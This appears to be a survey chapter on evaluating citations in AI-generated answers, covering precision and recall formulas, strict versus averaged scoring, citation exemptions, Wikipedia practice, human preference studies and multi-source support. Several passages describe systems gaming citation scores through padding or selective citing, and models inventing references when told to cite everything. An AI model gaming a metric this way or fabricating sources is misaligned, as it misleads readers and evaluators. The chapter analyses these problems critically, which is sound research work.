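F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A system that cited fifty pages for every statement might have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average would be 0.51, but F1 would be 0.04.

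Page E gets no credit, although it's a good source for the claim about sleep. If the writer had put the claims about sleep and memory in separate sentences, with E cited after the one about sleep, recall would rise to 0.75 and precision to 0.8, even though the claims and pages would be the same.

### Which words does a citation cover?

That result depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that a citation anywhere in a sentence applies to the whole sentence, which they acknowledge is crude. In "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", with a citation after each material, each citation clearly applies to the material it follows. A citation after two statements could cover both or only the last one.

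Human writers also vary in how much text they support with one citation. Fetahu, Markert and Anand (2017), in *Fine-Grained Citation Span Detection for References in Wikipedia*, marked which parts of the surrounding paragraph were covered by each of 509 citations to news and web pages. Most citations covered between half a sentence and a full sentence, but just over a quarter covered more than one. Some skipped a sentence in the middle.

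They marked a fragment as covered if the cited page supported it. That works for finding text that still lacks a source, but it would be useless for catching bad citations, because any claim the page didn't support would fall outside the citation's range. To catch those, a checker has to decide what a citation covers before looking at the source.

One method, *ALiiCE* (2024), parses the sentence's grammar and extracts a separate claim for each citation position. In the cycling sentence, A would then have to support only the claim about cardiovascular health and B only the one about cholesterol, and both would do so fully.

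In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead assign all of a sentence's citations to each of its subclaims. Their models answer questions about videos and cite timed segments of the picture or sound. Recall is the share of subclaims that the cited segments together fully support. Precision is the share of subclaim–citation pairs in which the citation is relevant to the subclaim.

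For the cycling sentence, this gives two subclaims with two citations each, or four pairs. Only two of the pairs match, so precision is 0.5, where Liu and colleagues' formula gives 1. A sentence with five subclaims and a separate source for each would score 0.2. Passing citations down is a reasonable way to measure recall, but it lowers the precision score of sentences that combine sources, even if every citation is in the right place.

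Wan and colleagues multiply the F1 score by coverage, the share of checkable sentences that have any citation, so that a model can't do well by citing only its easiest sentences. In a small human evaluation of 80 answers, Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% of the questions in one dataset correctly but scored only 16.3 out of 100 for attribution with coverage included. An automatic version of the score correlated at 0.86 with the human one, compared with 0.58 for a model that graded each sentence directly. Much of that agreement seems to come from coverage, where the correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.65 for precision and 0.59 for recall.

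### Quotes in clinical answers

A citation can also come after several sentences. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles this with an attribution window, in which a citation covers the *k* claim-bearing sentences before it, but none from before the previous citation. The main results use *k* = 1.

The size of the window hardly affects results for models that cite as they go. When it widens from one sentence to five, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with a citation rises from 98.0% to 98.3%. For GPT-4.1 mini, which tends to put its citations at the end, the share rises from 49.6% to 86.3%. Most of such an answer counts as uncited under a narrow window, but a wide one may match citations to unrelated sentences.

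The study tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. Each model received the same guideline sections and had to attach a short, word-for-word quote to every claim. A program checked that the quote was really in the source, and a language model judged whether the quotes alone supported the claim. These are some of the results, as percentages of all claims:

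| Model | Has a genuine quote | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

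Eleven of the 14 models attached genuine quotes to over 90% of their claims, but none had more than 78.3% of its claims fully supported. When a quote didn't fully support a claim, it usually left out a detail. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended counselling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not when to start.

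For partly supported claims with an unsupported addition, a model searched the guideline sections again and usually found a passage that supported the addition, so most of these details weren't invented (last column). Sentence length explains some of the difference between models, since longer sentences contain more details to support, but Claude Opus 5 also did worse than GPT-5.4 on claims under 25 words (59% against 81% of those with quotes).

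The instructions probably matter too, because they asked for a "SHORT" quote. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked instead for a quote that supports every point of the claim, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by an average of 11.3 points. Claude Opus 5 fully supported 54.0% of all claims, although two repeat runs with the original instructions had already reached about 43%.

The judge agreed well with two human annotators on 70 cases. A different judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter with every model, which suggests the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern.

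### The strict rule and the average

Claude Opus 5 scores 97.7% or 37.1% on the same claims, depending on whether partial support counts. The same choice comes up for a whole text. If *v* is 1 for a supported statement and 0 for an unsupported one, the two simplest scores for a text with *n* statements are:

strict score = min(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ)

average score = (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

If one of three statements in a text is unsupported, the strict score is 0 and the average is 0.67. The average is the chance that a statement picked at random from the text is supported, while the strict score shows whether the whole text is safe to use without checking it again.

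Requiring every statement to be supported makes sense when people will act on a text as a whole, such as instructions for taking a medicine. It's less useful for comparing systems that write long reports. If each statement has an independent 95% chance of being supported, 86% of three-sentence answers pass, but only 8% of fifty-sentence reports do. A report with one unsupported statement also fails just as one with twenty does.

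The average handles long texts better, but padding can inflate it. Adding seven obvious, well-sourced sentences to the three above raises the score from 0.67 to 0.9 without correcting anything. This matters when models are trained on the score. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a system that writes research reports, the citation reward gives 60% of its weight to the average F1 per claim and 40% to the share of citations that point to a real retrieved snippet. In a report with twenty claims, one unsupported claim would lower that reward by at most about 0.03.

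The strict rule has the opposite weakness, since the easiest way to avoid an unsupported statement is to write less. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) describes a method that removes low-scoring claims until everything left is likely to be supported. It finds the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each practice answer, then sets the cutoff high enough to remove that claim in a chosen share of the answers, such as 90%. An answer with no claims left passes by convention, so the pass rate means little unless we also know how much of the answers was kept.

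*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a compromise, the geometric mean, which a single weak claim pulls down sharply. Claims with support scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The whole text fails if the evidence contradicts any claim more strongly than it supports that claim. This seems sensible, because a contradicted claim is usually worse than one that lacks a source.

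Unreliable verdicts also affect averages less than they affect the strict rule, under which one changed verdict can reverse the result for an entire answer. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways to supply a model with documents, found that repeating the automatic check changed 10 to 14% of the verdicts on single claims. The overall rates moved by no more than four points, because many of the changes cancelled out.

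Scoring a system on many texts also requires choosing whether to average the texts' scores or pool their statements. Suppose a system writes one answer with two statements, both supported, and another with 18 statements, nine of them supported. Averaging the two answers' scores gives 0.75, while pooling all 20 statements gives 0.55. *DisasterVLG* (2026), which uses both methods, notes that pooling gives longer answers more weight. It also notes that the average of many F1 scores generally differs from the F1 of the average precision and recall, so two studies using the same formula can get different results.

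### Do people apply the strict rule?

Many benchmarks for checkers contain only one human label per text. The usual definition of "faithful" requires the source to support every sentence, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators often accept a summary when most of it is right.

The benchmarks had no human labels for single sentences, so five language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged each sentence. The researchers combined these verdicts with the strict rule and with the average, then measured how well each result correlated with the label for the whole text. They also reviewed texts labelled faithful in which every model had judged at least one sentence unsupported.

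| Benchmark | Models for which the average fits the labels better | Correlation for the largest model: strict / average | Texts labelled faithful with a sentence flagged | Reviewed flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

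The average fits better for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. Results are mixed on the other two datasets, where many of the differences are far smaller than the margin of error. In a simulation, the gap could be close to zero even when about half of the labels followed the average, so the mixed results don't show that the labels in those two datasets are strict.

The HaluEval result is the clearest statistically, but it isn't evidence about annotators because its labels come from how the dataset was built. Original news summaries count as faithful, and summaries that ChatGPT wrote to be wrong count as unfaithful. The original summaries sometimes include leftover website text that the article doesn't support, which explains some of the confirmed errors.

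When models judge in place of people, their false rejections add up under the strict rule, as with subclaims, but lower the average only slightly. The strict score could therefore fit the labels badly even if the annotators were strict. Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated how many errors their test could tolerate and estimated the models' error rates from 25 hand-labelled summaries per benchmark. All the estimates were below the limit. The researchers write that the confidence intervals were also below it, but in their results the intervals cross the limit for all five models on AggreFact-CNN and at least three on AggreFact-Other. More than half of the sentences sampled from AggreFact-Other were unusable fragments.

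The manual review is therefore the most convincing evidence. The researchers confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported, including one claiming that a football team had beaten both Arsenal and West Brom when the article supported only the win over West Brom. They repeated the test within single sentences, splitting each into about five subclaims. The average again fitted the human labels better, in all ten comparisons, but they confirmed only 9 of 20 flagged cases. So some labels do hide real errors, though it is harder to tell whether annotators noticed those errors and forgave them or missed them.

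A label that hides an error affects how researchers rank automatic checkers, because a checker loses a point for finding the error and gains one for missing it. The checker that scores as most accurate may simply be lenient in the same way as the annotators.

This could also have affected the experiments on dividing claims. Tang and colleagues found almost no benefit from checking subclaims under the strict rule, using a collection that includes both AggreFact sets. Some of the rejections counted as false may have been correct. To find out, annotators would need to judge every statement separately, which would also let researchers calculate both the strict score and the average from the same labels.

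## Which statements need a citation?

Citation recall counts only the statements that need support, so the score depends on which statements the evaluator decides need it. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, six of which have citations that fully support them. Recall is 60% if all ten need a citation and 100% if only those six do.

### Citing everything, or only what readers might doubt

Liu and colleagues hold that every statement a system makes about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic". A generated statement may be wrong even if it looks obvious, and it may not be obvious to every reader. They exempt only what the system says about itself, such as that it can't ban books, and questions to the user, such as "Would you like to learn more?"

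They took the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia, whose own rule is looser. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a reliable published source to exist for everything in an article, but editors only have to cite it for:

- quotations;
- material that someone has challenged;
- material that someone is likely to challenge;
- contentious claims about people who are alive or died recently.

Wikipedia's "Likely to be challenged" essay, which explains the policy but isn't a rule, defines "likely" as a more than 50% chance. An editor can therefore leave "The Pope is Catholic" without a footnote because hardly anyone would dispute it, but the same sentence would fail under AIS without a source.

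Wikipedia's looser rule works partly because other editors read the articles. Anyone who doubts a sentence can tag it "citation needed" or remove it, and whoever wants to keep it has to provide a source. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who may have asked the question because they don't know the subject. Such a reader will have trouble telling which sentences to question.

The main argument against citing everything is that it burdens the reader. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, want systems to cite only the most important information. They argue that people can't check claims when there are too few citations, and that too many make an answer slower to use and lead to worse decisions. This is plausible, but the works they cite for it are about cognitive load in teaching and information overload in general, so they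 are indirect evidence about citations in AI answers.

Much of the burden of citations also comes from how an interface displays them. A system could store a source for every statement, show markers only where readers are likely to want them, and reveal the rest on request. Readers could then check even obvious claims without seeing a footnote on every statement, though the system would still have to find all the sources.

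### What Wikipedia's editors do

For *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) read the citation rules of the English, French and Italian Wikipedias, asked 36 editors to explain their choices, and listed the reasons for adding or omitting a citation. Editors add citations for quotations, statistics, controversial claims, opinions, details of private lives, scientific claims and historical facts that aren't common knowledge. They omit them for common knowledge, for the plot of a book or film that the article is about, for claims cited elsewhere in the article, and for claims in the opening section that the body of the article supports. Both lists also have an "other" category.

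In a later round, 35 editors used this list to label sentences from Featured Articles, Wikipedia's highest-rated articles, with the citation markers removed. They judged that 255 of 335 sentences needed a citation. In about 80% of those cases the reason was a historical fact, a quotation or a scientific claim.

When Redi and colleagues compared individual editors' judgments with the published articles, the editors had asked for more citations than the articles contained. Their F1 score was 0.98 for sentences that had a citation, but only 0.61 for those that didn't. A small neural network trained on Featured Articles scored about 0.90 on both. Redi and colleagues suggest that editors err toward asking for a citation when they judge sentences quickly in an unfamiliar article, whereas a Featured Article reflects long discussion among people who know the subject.

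The network's win is less impressive than it looks. The test treats the published article as correct, so an editor who correctly flags a missing citation loses points. The strongest clue that a sentence had no citation was its position in the opening section, which is unrelated to what the sentence claims. This clue doesn't help with a chatbot's answer, which may have neither an opening section nor a body to support it.

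### Hard cases

Liu and colleagues reject an exemption for common knowledge, but other papers use one. In *LaMDA* (2022), which describes a Google chatbot, crowdworkers judged whether the model's claims went beyond simple common sense. A prompt in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) also lists common knowledge as a reason not to cite.

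This exemption works only if whoever applies it already knows whether the claim is true. "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false but sounds like common knowledge. A judge that shares the misconception will exempt the sentence, so nobody will check it.

Whether an opinion needs a citation depends on whose opinion it is. "Critics found the film dull" is a factual claim about critics and needs a source. If a chatbot writes "I found the film dull", no outside source could show whether that is true, and LaMDA's crowdworkers likewise set aside claims about the persona that the model had improvised. "The film is dull" is harder to classify. A review could support it under the "according to" test, and a citation would at least show the reader whose judgment it is.

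Hedged statements still need citations, because hedging weakens a claim without removing it. "This drug may cause headaches" still implies there is some reason to expect headaches, which a source may or may not support. If hedged sentences were exempt, a system could avoid citing anything by writing "may" throughout. In "I'm not certain, but the bridge opened in 1932", the words "I'm not certain" are about the system, but the date still needs a source.

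It is less clear whether conclusions and calculations need a citation. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) exempts statements that a model derives from its own earlier sentences, such as the conclusion that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories. Readers can check the arithmetic if the answer gives the figures behind it and cites them. But the exemption also covers wrong calculations, so the system would not be penalized for an arithmetic mistake. AIS handles this better, at least when the figures come from one page, because the generic hearer who worked out George Harrison's age from two dates can also do this calculation and would reject a wrong result.

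A summary of cited sentences seems to need no citation of its own, but only if it adds no new claims. Suppose three cited sentences each report that a drug lowered blood pressure in a small trial, and the answer ends, "The drug is therefore a safe treatment for hypertension." None of the trials showed that the drug was safe, so the last sentence adds a claim even though it looks like a summary. To decide whether a summary is exempt, a judge has to compare it with the sentences before it, which is most of the work of checking the summary.

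Statements that repeat the user's question may also need a citation. Xu and colleagues exempt them, and "You're asking about the significance of Newton's First Law of Motion" clearly needs no source. But they also exempt a sentence stating that people falling asleep sometimes hear sounds as extremely loud. The user had asked why this happens, so the sentence only repeats the user's assumption, but it is still a claim about the world. Under the same rule, a system asked which linguist invented the lightbulb could affirm that a linguist invented it without citing a source or being penalized.

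Liu and colleagues' exemption for questions would also cover "Would you like to read about Edison's career as a linguist?", which assumes that Edison had such a career. A better rule would exempt the question but require a source for any factual claim it assumes.

The exemption in *CiteEval* for facts from the model's memory is the hardest to defend. If the retrieved documents give only the molar mass of phenol and the model adds that its formula is C₆H₅OH, Xu and colleagues don't count the missing citation. They reason that the model had no document to cite. That is a fair way to judge the model, but readers can't check the claim from the answer. A system could also improve its score by relying on memory more often, even though facts from memory are the ones for which readers most need a source.

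### Rules for automatic judges

Most evaluations now leave these decisions to a language model. *LongCite* (2024), which covers question answering over long documents, uses a model to check whether each uncited sentence is a factual statement based on the document. Introductions, transitions, summaries and inferences from earlier parts of the answer don't need a citation. The model that writes the answer gets nearly the same rule and marks such sentences with an empty citation.

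Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a similar judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* to train a system that writes research reports. The judge's prompt requires a citation for any concrete factual claim, including numbers, comparisons and experimental results. It exempts introductory phrases, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims that already have citations. The paper's description of the reward also exempts reasoning steps, but the prompt doesn't mention them. Since the prompt requires citations for numbers, the judge might well treat the Oreo calculation as needing one.

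*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of mistakes in AI research reports, prompts a judge to sort uncited sentences into five groups: those whose source appears elsewhere in the same section, those whose source appears in an earlier section, recaps, sentences that need no citation, and specific claims with no source. The judge may assume that a nearby citation covers a claim only if it clearly does. This improves on a simple yes or no, because a reader who finds the source one sentence earlier is much better off than one who finds none.

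| Evaluation | Uncited sentences that are exempt | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Statements about the system; questions to the user | Left out |
| *LongCite* | Introductions, transitions, summaries, inferences from earlier text | Full marks |
| Xu and colleagues | Restated questions, reasoning, failures to find an answer, transitions, facts from memory | Left out |
| Zhu and colleagues | Introductions, transitions, restated questions, summaries of cited claims | Full marks |

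### One answer, four scores

The last column matters as much as the list of exemptions. Suppose the answer with six supported sentences also contains two unsourced facts and two transitions. The table shows its score under four rules, before and after the system adds five more transitions.

| Rule | Original answer | With five more transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence counts | 60% | 40% |
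| Transitions are left out | 75% | 75% |
| Transitions get full marks | 80% | 87% |
| Only cited sentences count | 100% | 100% |

Leaving exempt sentences out of the average is the most sensible of these rules, because padding then doesn't change the score and the two unsourced facts still lower it. Giving them full marks rewards padding, although the incentive is tiny in Zhu and colleagues' training. The average score per claim makes up only 12% of the total reward, which runs from 0 to 1, so raising that average from 80% to 87% would add less than 0.01.

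One reason to count only cited sentences, as Xu and colleagues point out, is that people using a commercial search engine see only the pages it cites, so they can judge only those citations. But a system scored this way can get 100% by citing a source for one easy sentence and leaving the rest uncited.

Xu and colleagues scored 12 models twice, once with a penalty for missing citations and once on cited sentences alone. LongCite-9B, from the *LongCite* project, scored 0.564 with the penalty and 0.843 without it. Llama-3-70b ranked first with the penalty (0.909, against 0.898 for GPT-4o), but GPT-4o ranked first without it (0.949, against 0.926 for Llama-3-70b). Models that wrote longer answers tended to leave a larger share of their statements uncited.

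The LongCite models beat commercial models in their developers' evaluation. Xu and colleagues suggest this was partly because the evaluation gives the highest rating to every sentence that needs no citation, which favours long answers with many such sentences. A published citation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sentences it covers.

### Which sentences do people want cited?

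All of these rules come from researchers or Wikipedia editors. Ando and Harada asked other people instead. They took sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged for some problem, sorted them into eight categories, and paired sentences from different categories. For each pair, a participant chose which sentence should get the citation. The study had 402 participants, and 2,596 pairs remained after those with broken text were removed.

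The last column below averages each category's results against the other seven, so 50% means no overall preference.

| Category | What editors had flagged | Average share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Medical content | Health claims with no source | 63% |
| Unclear | Text that is hard to understand | 52% |
| Jargon | Very technical wording or unexplained acronyms | 51% |
| Point of view | Possible bias | 49% |
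| Doubt | Dubious or disputed claims | 49% |
| Sic | Errors copied from the source | 47% |
| Missing information | No clear person, time, place or thing | 47% |
| Vague | Vague or evasive wording | 44% |

Participants favored medical content over every other category, most strongly over vague text (76% of the time). The other preferences are weak. Each pair of categories has only about 93 comparisons, so the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, and most of the differences within individual pairs could be due to chance.

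Even the medical result has a second possible explanation. Editors had labelled these sentences "medical citation needed", so an experienced editor had already decided that each one lacked a source, while the sentences in the other categories had different problems. Participants may have responded to the medical subject, to the kind of unsupported claim that makes an editor ask for a source, or to both.

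Surprisingly, readers chose dubious and disputed sentences slightly less than half the time, even though Wikipedia's policy implies that claims someone is likely to challenge need citations most. Perhaps readers couldn't tell that the claims were doubtful. That would count against any system that relies on readers to ask for a source when something looks wrong.

Ando and Harada then gave the same pairs to 11 language models. Agreement with the participants ranged from 50.0% for Llama 1B, which is no better than guessing, to 62.7% for DeepSeek Chat. They also compared how often people and models chose three types of sentence, wherever these appeared in the pairs:

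| Chooser | Agreement with people | "Citation needed" sentences chosen | Sentences with numbers chosen | Sentences with people's names chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 62.7% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 70B | 61.6% | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.5% | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | 61.2% | 56.7% | 45.4% |
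| Mistral Small | 57.3% | 64.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |

Every model except Llama 1B chose sentences that editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did. Llama 70B had the largest gap, 16 percentage points, which Ando and Harada report as a relative increase of 27.4%. All the models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did. Mistral Small chose them 22.6% less often in relative terms, while the gap for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 was under one percentage point. All the models also chose sentences with names less often than people did, with Llama 70B 20.1% below the human rate. People had only a slight preference for sentences with names, choosing them 51.7% of the time.

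Ando and Harada attribute the "citation needed" result to training data, because the tag is very common on Wikipedia, but they didn't test this explanation. The models may simply agree with the editors more than the participants did, and an editor who asks for a source often has a good reason. If so, matching ordinary readers more closely would make the models worse at spotting unsupported claims.

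The agreement figures are also hard to judge because only one person rated each pair, so we don't know how often two people would agree. Suppose three quarters of readers would prefer the same sentence in each pair. A model that always picked the majority's choice would still match a single participant only 75% of the time. If readers were more evenly split, 62.7% could be close to the best possible result.

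To see whether training could close the gap, Ando and Harada used about half of the pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on examples of preferred and rejected outputs. On the remaining pairs, agreement rose by 11.8% for Llama 1B, 9.1% for Llama 3B and 9.7% for Mistral Large, but fell by 0.2% for Mistral Small and 1.6% for Llama 70B. These are also relative changes, so Llama 1B went from about 50% to about 56%, still below most of the larger models without training.

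The study can't show how many citations an answer should have. Participants had to choose one sentence from each pair, even if they thought both needed a citation or neither did. All the sentences also came from text that editors had found fault with, which may not resemble a fluent answer from a chatbot.

### When do models cite?

Choosing between two finished sentences is also different from deciding to add a citation while writing. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found no formal citations in 3,030 answers from ten models, but the prompts in the appendix told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references. The result shows only that the models followed instructions, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that models don't cite spontaneously. The models were also small or mid-sized and had no search tool.

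When Naser did ask for references, the automatic check failed to confirm between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the model. More than half of the unconfirmed references were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold for a match, but others were distorted or invented. Requiring a citation for every statement is therefore risky for a model that can't look anything up, because the easiest way to comply is to invent citations.

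In the small Llama model that van Dort and Heuss studied, the decision to cite depended heavily on matching names. Their prompt told the model to cite the document if it contained relevant information, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. They measured the decision by how much more likely the model was to produce the opening bracket of a citation than the full stop that would end the sentence.

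The process starts in the earliest layer, where the model registers a name in the document, such as "Uganda". When the name appears again in the question, the model's representation of it includes a signal that it also appeared in the document. Components in the middle layers add to this signal, and later ones shift the output towards the bracket or the full stop. Disrupting a single component in the middle layers could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component was enough to produce a citation, so the model seems to need several signals at once.

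Van Dort and Heuss could also adjust the behaviour directly. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations in the cases they targeted, and weakening a smaller set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. Across all questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more unwanted ones, which suggests that the components partly control how readily the model cites in general.

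In this experiment, a claim needed a citation if the document was relevant, regardless of how obvious or surprising the claim was. A model that follows this rule will cite a relevant document for the capital of Uganda but give no source for a doubtful claim from memory. Wikipedia's citation guidance for editors is nearly the opposite.

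## How can a statement be attributed to several sources?

In *Towards Improved Multi-Source Attribution for Long-Form Answer Generation*, Patel, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) distinguish two things that several citations after a sentence can mean. Each source may support the statement independently, or the statement may need all of them together. A reader with time to open only one page needs to know which it is, because one page is enough to check the statement only if the sources are independent.

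### How sources combine

Sources can bear on a statement together in at least six ways:

- Each source suffices. In an example from Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, three news articles report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a drug recall in Class I, its most severe tier. Any one of them supports the statement.
- Each source covers a part. An answer names two universities where the American politician Rick Scott studied, the University of Missouri–Kansas City and Southern Methodist University. One page mentions only Missouri and another only Southern Methodist.
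- The sources form a chain. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, use a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004.
- The statement is a new fact computed from others. If three pages each give the running time of one *Lord of the Rings* film, together they support a total of 558 minutes, a figure that none of them contains.
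- The statement generalises over many studies, as in "most trials find that the drug lowers blood pressure".
- The sources conflict. In the recall story, the company blamed an impurity from a supplier, while FDA investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio.

Generalisations are especially hard to attribute to a list of sources. Five trials that each found an effect don't support a claim about "most trials" unless the reader knows how many other trials there are. Counting trials can also mislead, because several small trials may each be inconclusive and still show a clear effect when researchers pool the data. A systematic review addresses the first problem by using a stated method to search for every relevant study, and a meta-analysis addresses the second by pooling the results. A system that finds either one can cite it instead of the individual trials.

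When sources conflict, adding a citation can leave a claim unsupported. Suppose a company says an impurity came from a supplier, but the FDA traces the contamination to the company's Ohio plant. The company's statement supports blaming the supplier, but nobody would affirm that claim "according to the company and the FDA". The system can fix this by writing that the company blamed a supplier and the FDA traced the contamination to the Ohio plant, so that each source supports part of the sentence.

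Researchers haven't settled on names for these forms, and two datasets use "intersection" differently. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAQA, a dataset for testing automatic judges, where "intersection" means that facts from several sources share an entity. For example, the question may be which actor played both Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You* and the Joker, when one page names Heath Ledger as Patrick and another names him as the Joker. In CiteControl, Buchmann and Gurevych's benchmark, "intersection" means combining facts into a new one, such as the time between two events.

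| Form of support | Name in CAQA | Name in CiteControl |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | Union | Left out for lack of data |
| Facts that share an entity | Intersection | No category of its own |
| Chain | Concatenation | Multi-hop |
| New fact computed from others | Left for future work | Intersection |

### Can sources support a conclusion that none of them contains?

When a statement is inferred from a chain of facts or computed from them, it doesn't appear in any of the cited sources, so it's fair to ask whether those sources support it.

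Under Rashkin and colleagues' AIS definition, several passages may together support a statement through "certain forms of multi-hop reasoning". These include arithmetic, but the definition doesn't list the others. Wikipedia's no original research policy is much stricter. Editors may not combine A from one source with B from another to imply a conclusion C, unless a reliable source has already made the same argument about the article's topic. The rule also applies to combining two parts of a single source.

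The policy illustrates the danger with two sentences about the United Nations. In the first, the UN aims to maintain peace, *but* there have been 160 wars since its creation. In the second, it has the same aim, *and* there have been *only* 160 wars. The first suggests that the UN has failed and the second that it has succeeded, but the same two sources support the facts in both. Both sentences pass the "according to" test because the suggestion is an implicature, as it was in the Facebook post about Nancy Pelosi's Tesla stock.

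The best argument for the strict rule is that a writer can argue for a conclusion just by choosing which facts to put side by side, and a reader who checks every citation will find nothing wrong. Readers also have little reason to trust a conclusion that comes from an anonymous editor rather than a published source, and the same is arguably true of a conclusion that comes from a chatbot.

People ask questions that no single source answers. A system that could only repeat single sources would have to refuse to add up three running times from different sources. A conclusion that follows from true premises is also true, and the reader can check each premise.

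In practice, the two standards differ less than they seem to. Wikipedia exempts routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out someone's age, if editors agree that the result is correct and meaningful. George Harrison's age and the 558 minutes would probably both qualify.

Most of the risk comes from premises that no source supplies. The answer about the coup rests on four:

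1. Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo (one document).
2. A coup took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004 (another document).
3. Both documents mean the same Kinshasa (unstated).
4. Kinshasa was already the capital in 2004 (unstated).

The unstated premises hold here, but similar ones can fail. Abuja is the capital of Nigeria, but a meeting there in 1985 wasn't a meeting in the capital, because the government only moved there from Lagos in 1991. Someone who assumes that a page about the footballer Ann Jansson and a page about her namesake describe the same person will wrongly credit the footballer with an athletics medal. And if one of the three film pages gives the length of the extended edition, the total running time won't match any version of the trilogy. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors also shouldn't compare statistics from sources that use different methods.

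A sensible compromise is to allow the inference but have the system state the facts behind it. The system could write "In Kinshasa, the capital of the DR Congo, a coup took place on 28 March 2004", with one citation after the country's name and another at the end. Each source then supports the part it is cited for, and the reader can see how the parts fit together. This works for chains and sums, but it wouldn't help with the UN sentences, where all the facts are already stated and the problem is what a reader may infer from them.

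### Minimal sufficient sets

To work out which citations a statement needs, we can look for a minimal sufficient set. A set of sources *M* is minimal and sufficient for a statement *s* if:

- *M* supports *s*;
- no proper subset of *M* supports *s*.

The statement about the Class I recall has three such sets of one article each, while the date of the coup has one set of two documents.

The number of sources needed also depends on what the reader knows. Someone who already knows that Kinshasa is the capital needs only the report of the coup. AIS sets no limit on background knowledge, so it doesn't specify how many sources a chain needs.

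*Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to search for these sets among candidate sentences. The model first judges whether each sentence supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. It then combines the partly supporting sentences into pairs, then larger groups, and stops at the first size that gives full support. This makes the requirement slightly stricter than the definition above. If sentence A is enough by itself and B and C are enough together, both {A} and {B, C} meet the definition, but the search returns only {A}.

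Finding the smallest set of sources that together cover every part of a claim is a version of the set cover problem. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A sentence with three citations has seven combinations to test, but 20 retrieved documents have over a million. Li and colleagues consider their method too slow for a live system and suggest using it to build datasets.

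They tested it on 528 claims from Wikipedia and 268 from biomedical papers. Its top suggestion exactly matched a human-chosen set for 64% of the Wikipedia claims and 59% of the biomedical ones, compared with 46% and 24% when the same model named the set directly. These figures only measure agreement with annotators. Annotators are good at finding one set but rarely find them all, and they often add extra sentences for context. Most of the Wikipedia claims also needed only one supporting sentence, since the smallest human-chosen set for each averaged 1.3 sentences.

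Joint support is far more common in *MiniVer-V* (2026), a dataset for checking short videos. Annotators found a single piece of evidence sufficient for only 16% of its 195 samples, and the average evidence set had 3.7 pieces, out of about 28 available. Part of the difference probably comes from how finely each dataset divides its evidence.

### Why removing one source at a time fails

A citation test that removes one source and checks whether the others still support the statement fails when two sources each suffice. If articles A and B both report the Class I recall, either one supports the statement without the other. The test therefore marks both as unnecessary, but a system that deleted both would have no source left.

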